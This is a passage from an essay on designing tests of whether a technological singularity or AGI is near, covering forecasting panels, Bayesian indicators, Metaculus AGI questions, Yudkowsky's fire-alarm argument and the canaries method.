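In a better test, the same panel would answer similar questions every year about the year ahead, giving ranges that should contain the outcome 80 per cent of the time. If the future were becoming harder to foresee, either the ranges would widen faster than the growth rate explains, or many more than a fifth of the outcomes would fall outside them. Disagreement between forecasters would also be worth tracking. Murphy and colleagues found that it accounted for about half of the total variation in their experts' forecasts, and the experts'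 own uncertainty for the other half.

The panel would have to cover several subjects, because in 2026 mathematics was much less predictable than the economy. Todd points out that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

Whether the panel may use AI matters too. On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, for the first time, and AIs also came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. If people use such systems, forecasts might improve as a singularity approaches, even as unaided people become worse at predicting events. Kurzweil would accept this, since he expects the singularity to baffle only people who have not enhanced their minds. But asking what the world will be like after a singularity is a conditional question, one that asks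 what would happen if something else happened first. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI was significantly worse a year ago at such questions, and that experts still rate it below the best human forecasters on them.

People have already made a few forecasts of that kind. Metaculus asks what the world will look like five years after AGI. The median forecasts are that world output will grow by 7.4 per cent a year and that the American employment rate will be about 40 per cent, compared with roughly 60 per cent now. Only 35 people answered the first question and 28 the second. Still, if AGI arrives and the outcomes fall within the middle of the forecast ranges, that will be evidence that AGI was not a singularity under the unpredictability definition. This kind of test is possible but slow, because forecasts written before the event can be scored only afterwards.

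### Vinge's symptoms

Vinge didn't rely on unpredictability alone. He listed symptoms that people should see as the singularity approached:

- Automation would replace higher and higher-level jobs, and truly productive work would belong to a shrinking elite.
- Ideas would spread faster, and even the most radical would soon become commonplace. He thought the delay had fallen from decades in the 1960s to about 18 months.
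- Other creative people would share the difficulty that science-fiction writers had in imagining a future beyond the singularity.
- The singularity itself would become a commonplace notion.

The last of these has clearly happened but is weak evidence. Executives who want to attract investment have a reason to talk about a singularity whether or not one is coming. The internet would make ideas spread faster in either case, and Vinge admitted that he might be losing his imagination with age. Jobs are the best item on the list, because statistical offices count them and mass unemployment among highly trained people would be hard to explain without capable AI. National figures have not shown such unemployment so far.

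Vinge didn't say how likely each symptom would be if a singularity were coming and if one were not, so readers cannot work out how much seeing a symptom should change their minds.

### Writing the test down

Suppose a group wants to test whether recursive self-improvement is near. It first sets a criterion and a date: by the end of 2029, a developer must have produced, with no human research, a model that does better on a test that outsiders chose. The group thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of this.

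Next, the group chooses indicators to check at the end of 2027. One is that METR repeats its study of Anthropic and finds the company's models improving at least four times as fast as before October 2025. Another is that some leading company releases a model that breaks the record on a well-known benchmark. The group writes down how likely each indicator is if the event is near and how likely it is if the event is not near. The numbers here are invented.

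| Indicator | Likelihood if the event is near | Likelihood if it is not | Chance of the event if the indicator appears | Chance if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research speed-up reaches fourfold | 80% | 20% | 31% | 2.7% |
| A model breaks a benchmark record | 95% | 90% | 10.5% | 5.3% |

The 31 per cent comes from counting cases in 1,000 hypothetical situations like the present one. The event is near in 100 of them and not near in 900. The speed-up appears in 80 of the 100 and 180 of the 900, so the event is near in 80 of the 260 situations with a speed-up, or 31 per cent. The benchmark record appears in 95 of the 100 and 810 of the 900, so the event is near in 95 of the 905 situations with a record, or 10.5 per cent.

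A new record would barely support the believers' view, even though it is 95 per cent likely if they are right, because it is almost as likely if they are wrong. The ratio between the two likelihoods is only 1.06, compared with 4 for the speed-up. If no model broke a record in a whole year, the group's estimate would roughly halve, because such a year is twice as likely when the event is not near as when it is.

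The last column also shows which results would lower the group's confidence, and the group should state these in advance. If seeing an indicator would raise its confidence, not seeing it must lower it, so it is a mistake to expect to become more confident whatever happens. The speed-up has a 26 per cent chance of appearing. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, the group's later estimates average exactly 10 per cent, the same as its starting estimate.

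People who start with different probabilities can still use the same test if they agree in advance on how strong the evidence would be. After seeing the speed-up, someone who began at 1 per cent should move to about 4 per cent, and someone who began at 50 per cent should move to 80 per cent.

People can check only one of the two likelihoods against history, by counting how often an indicator has appeared in years when no singularity followed. Benchmark records, for example, have been broken almost every year. There is no such history for the years before a singularity, so the other likelihood has to come from theory. If the group should have said 50 per cent for the speed-up instead of 20, seeing it would raise the chance of a singularity only to 15 per cent.

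Overlapping indicators are another source of error. Three independent indicators as strong as the speed-up would raise the chance from 10 to 88 per cent. If all three had the same cause, such as one surge of investment, they would provide little more evidence than one of them, and the correct figure would stay near 31 per cent. The software and computing indicators in Stanford's Transformation Tracker overlap in this way.

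Finally, the group names a resolver, a person or organisation that will decide whether the criterion and the indicators have been met. METR is a reasonable choice for the speed-up, because it doesn't sell AI models and has seen Anthropic's internal data. But Anthropic could withdraw that access, or METR could decide not to repeat the study. The group should therefore name a substitute and agree what to do if nobody can produce an answer, because each side would otherwise interpret the lack of one in its own favour.

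### How Metaculus's questions have aged

Metaculus has run two of the longest attempts to write down a test for AGI. The easier question dates from January 2020. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asks for a single system that can do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots;
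- score well on Winograd schemas, which are sentences whose pronouns a reader can understand only with some common sense;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, after seeing fewer than ten such exams in training;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

In 2020 these were sensible and varied choices, but each now has a different problem. The Loebner Prize last ran in 2019. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) resolved as "Ambiguous". The limit on SAT exams in the training data made sense when researchers assembled that data by hand, but developers now train models on much of the internet and can hardly know how many of the exams it contains. The game is probably the least useful test now, because no company has much to gain from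 proving that its best model can play it.

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) predicted that the Turing test would be the hardest of the four criteria to meet, because it is the only one in which somebody actively tries to make the system fail. By February 2026, the business professor Ethan Mollick counted every criterion except the game as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). Mollick credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, and different systems had met the other two criteria, but the question requires one system to meet all four.

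The forecasts have moved back and forth. The first row combines two Metaculus questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* as of December 2024 and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) as of February 2025.

| When people forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI | From weakly general AI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | December 2026 | April 2030 | No figure |
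| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 32.8 months |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 28.1 months |

Between the first row and the last, AI advanced faster than most forecasters had expected, yet the median date for weakly general AI moved nine months later. The most likely reason is that forecasters are now predicting both when a system could pass the tests and when somebody will run them and announce the result. In October 2026 they still gave about a 25 per cent chance to dates before 23 September, so some of them evidently thought a qualifying system might already exist without anyone having shown that it qualified.

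The forecasts are also inconsistent. Adding 28.1 months to September 2027 gives superintelligence in about January 2030, ten months before the first general AI. A year earlier, the same calculation gave a date for superintelligence almost three years before general AI. Medians from different groups of forecasters don't have to add up, and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. But the wording of the questions probably explains much of the inconsistency. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the stricter criteria, which include a two-hour Turing test with images and audio in which judges try to identify the machine. Metaculus also requires the system to assemble a complicated model car, which takes a robot, so a machine could surpass every scientist and still fail that requirement.

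Kapor and Kurzweil avoided some of these problems in their bet by writing rules for their own test instead of relying on somebody else's prize. The more general remedy is to schedule reviews, say every two years, in which a committee could replace any criterion that nobody can apply any longer. The committee would have to choose the replacement before anyone knows how current systems perform on it.

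### The fire-alarm debate

Even a well-made test may not persuade people. In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues that no event before AGI will convince everyone that it is close. He cites a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students responded to the smoke 75 per cent of the time when they were alone, but only 10 per cent when they sat with two actors who ignored it.

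Yudkowsky concludes that people hesitate because they fear looking foolish. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false. But when an alarm sounds, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so they can leave without embarrassment. He expects AI to produce plenty of warning signs but no shared signal like an alarm. People will be able to dispute every sign, because whenever AI does something impressive, they learn about the task as well as about AI. He thinks that when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned that a machine can play chess without much general ability.

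People who write down likelihoods in advance can misjudge them. Before 1997, someone might have judged a computer's chess victory four times as likely if AGI was near than if it was not, when the true ratio was close to 1. Yudkowsky says the first impressive tasks AI accomplishes will be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. The ratios people write down for early milestones will therefore tend to be too high, and a careful tester should lower them.

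Yudkowsky doubts that experts would know if AGI were close. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one. These are selected examples, and a list of experts who correctly said "not yet" would be much longer. But Yudkowsky's main point is that an expert who does not yet see how to build something feels much the same whether it is two years away or fifty, and this doesn't depend on how often experts are wrong.

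At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing that they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them replied, one of whom was confident that AI would not reach 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas. AI was scoring 50 to 60 per cent at the time, and within months a new system reached about 70 per cent. Yudkowsky wanted to show how little the panel could rule out, but his question is also a good way to design a test. Anyone who says that a singularity is far off can name the least impressive achievement that would change their mind if it happened by a given date.

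Grace (2021) agrees that people hide their fear but disputes the account of alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, participants who sat with actors stayed in the room even though a real fire alarm was ringing. She argues that people escape most dangers without any single moment of agreement. Evidence accumulates, discussion grows, and a few brave people speak early and make speaking up less embarrassing for the rest. A reader who replied in *Beyond fire alarms* accepts that natural alarms are rare but thinks this is the problem, because nobody has paid for a way to create shared knowledge of the danger.

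Events since then support parts of both accounts. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as achievements that people once expected to signal AGI. As Yudkowsky predicted, none of them produced agreement when AI managed it. But opinion shifted in November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes several prominent forecasters bringing their dates forward, and complains that they should have done so months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said.

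That change was partly reasonable, since METR had seen internal data that others had not. It may also have been partly the social effect that Yudkowsky describes, because citing an independent evaluator is safer than citing a company that profits from excitement. Grace thinks that real alarms may work partly by giving cautious people something objective to point to. An agreed criterion with a named resolver would do the same. It wouldn't force anyone to act, but people who did act would not have to defend their own interpretation of the evidence.

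### Canaries

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a way to find early warnings for AI, which it calls canaries after the birds coal miners carried to detect poisonous gas. Experts list the milestones on the way to some event, then map them by drawing an arrow from each milestone to the ones that depend on it. The canaries are the milestones with the most outgoing arrows, or bottlenecks that block the way to something important.

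Their main illustration concerns AI that performs like an average adult on the cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. They used interviews in which 25 experts from several disciplines had named the main limitations of machine learning, and turned each limitation into a milestone. Three candidates stood out:

- **Variable binding:** forming abstract representations and attaching symbols to them, which they thought would support grammar and mathematical reasoning.
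- **Flexible memory:** storing knowledge so that the system can retrieve, reuse and update it, which continual learning would need.
- **Positing unobservables:** using concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

Progress since 2021 gives an informal check of the map. AI now does mathematics extremely well, so either systems have acquired variable binding or mathematics did not require it. Nobody can easily tell which, because variable binding happens inside a system and is harder to observe than a proof, which anyone can read. Variable binding was therefore not much use as a warning, since people noticed the mathematics first.

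Flexible memory has held up better as a test. GPT-5 still scored zero for storing long-term memories, and The Week quotes Bostrom comparing AI in 2026 to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Outsiders can also test flexible memory fairly directly by teaching a system something on Monday and checking on Friday whether it can use what it learned in a new task.

A bottleneck is mainly useful for ruling out that the event has arrived. If the event requires flexible memory, the absence of flexible memory is strong evidence that the event has not happened. The appearance of flexible memory is much weaker evidence that the event is near, because other bottlenecks may remain. Likewise, the group could learn more from the absence of the benchmark record than from its appearance.

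Cremer and Whittlestone drew the map themselves to illustrate the method, and call it far from definitive. They acknowledge that experts may miss dependencies, and that publishing a map of important milestones might help developers reach them sooner. They also note that a canary is useful only if its warning comes some time before the event, and that in some cases one milestone may lead to the rest very quickly. They would rather monitor a few false canaries than miss a real one. That is sensible when monitoring takes little effort, but a canary that may be false should change anyone's probability estimate less than a well-tested indicator would.

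### Faults in a definition

Testing a definition is different from testing a forecast, because a definition can't be false, though it can be vague, unmeasurable or irrelevant. Von Foerster's forecast of infinite population on 13 November 2026 was false, but that did not refute the idea of growth that reaches infinity. Good's ultraintelligent machine did not arrive in the twentieth century, but his definition of one is as usable as it was in 1965.

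A definition is vague if people who agree on the facts still disagree about whether it applies. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* gives the example of AI that can "match humans at most tasks". Anyone can test for vagueness before the event by giving ten judges the same description of an imaginary system and asking each separately whether it qualifies. If they split evenly, more evidence about real systems won't settle the disagreement.

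The quickest way to check whether a definition can be measured is to ask for today's value. An economist can say how fast world output grew last year, and METR can give a current model's time horizon, with a margin of error. "A million times more intelligent" sounds clear but fails this check, because nobody can say by what factor technology has multiplied human intelligence so far. If nobody can give a value for this year, people are unlikely to agree on one in 2045.

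The third fault is easy to overlook because a definition can be clear and measurable but still beside the point. Metaculus once asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release. The answer was plainly no, but the question was about the company's announcements, not what its model could do. A test's designer can look for this fault in advance by imagining that the criterion has been met but little else has changed, and then that much has changed but the criterion has not been met. For example, AI could do all scientific research while Metaculus's easier question stays open because nobody has tried the Atari game.

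Making a vague definition precise can make it depend on incidental details. Metaculus replaced the vague idea of AGI with four precise tasks, which made its question depend on an Atari game and a defunct prize. Someone could likewise make the unpredictability definition measurable by choosing 100 forecasting questions, but if forecasters then did badly on all 100, people could reasonably argue that the questions did not cover what mattered. A test should therefore state the definition and the criterion separately, and explain why meeting the criterion would be good evidence that the definition had been met. Critics can then challenge that explanation while there is still time to change the criterion.
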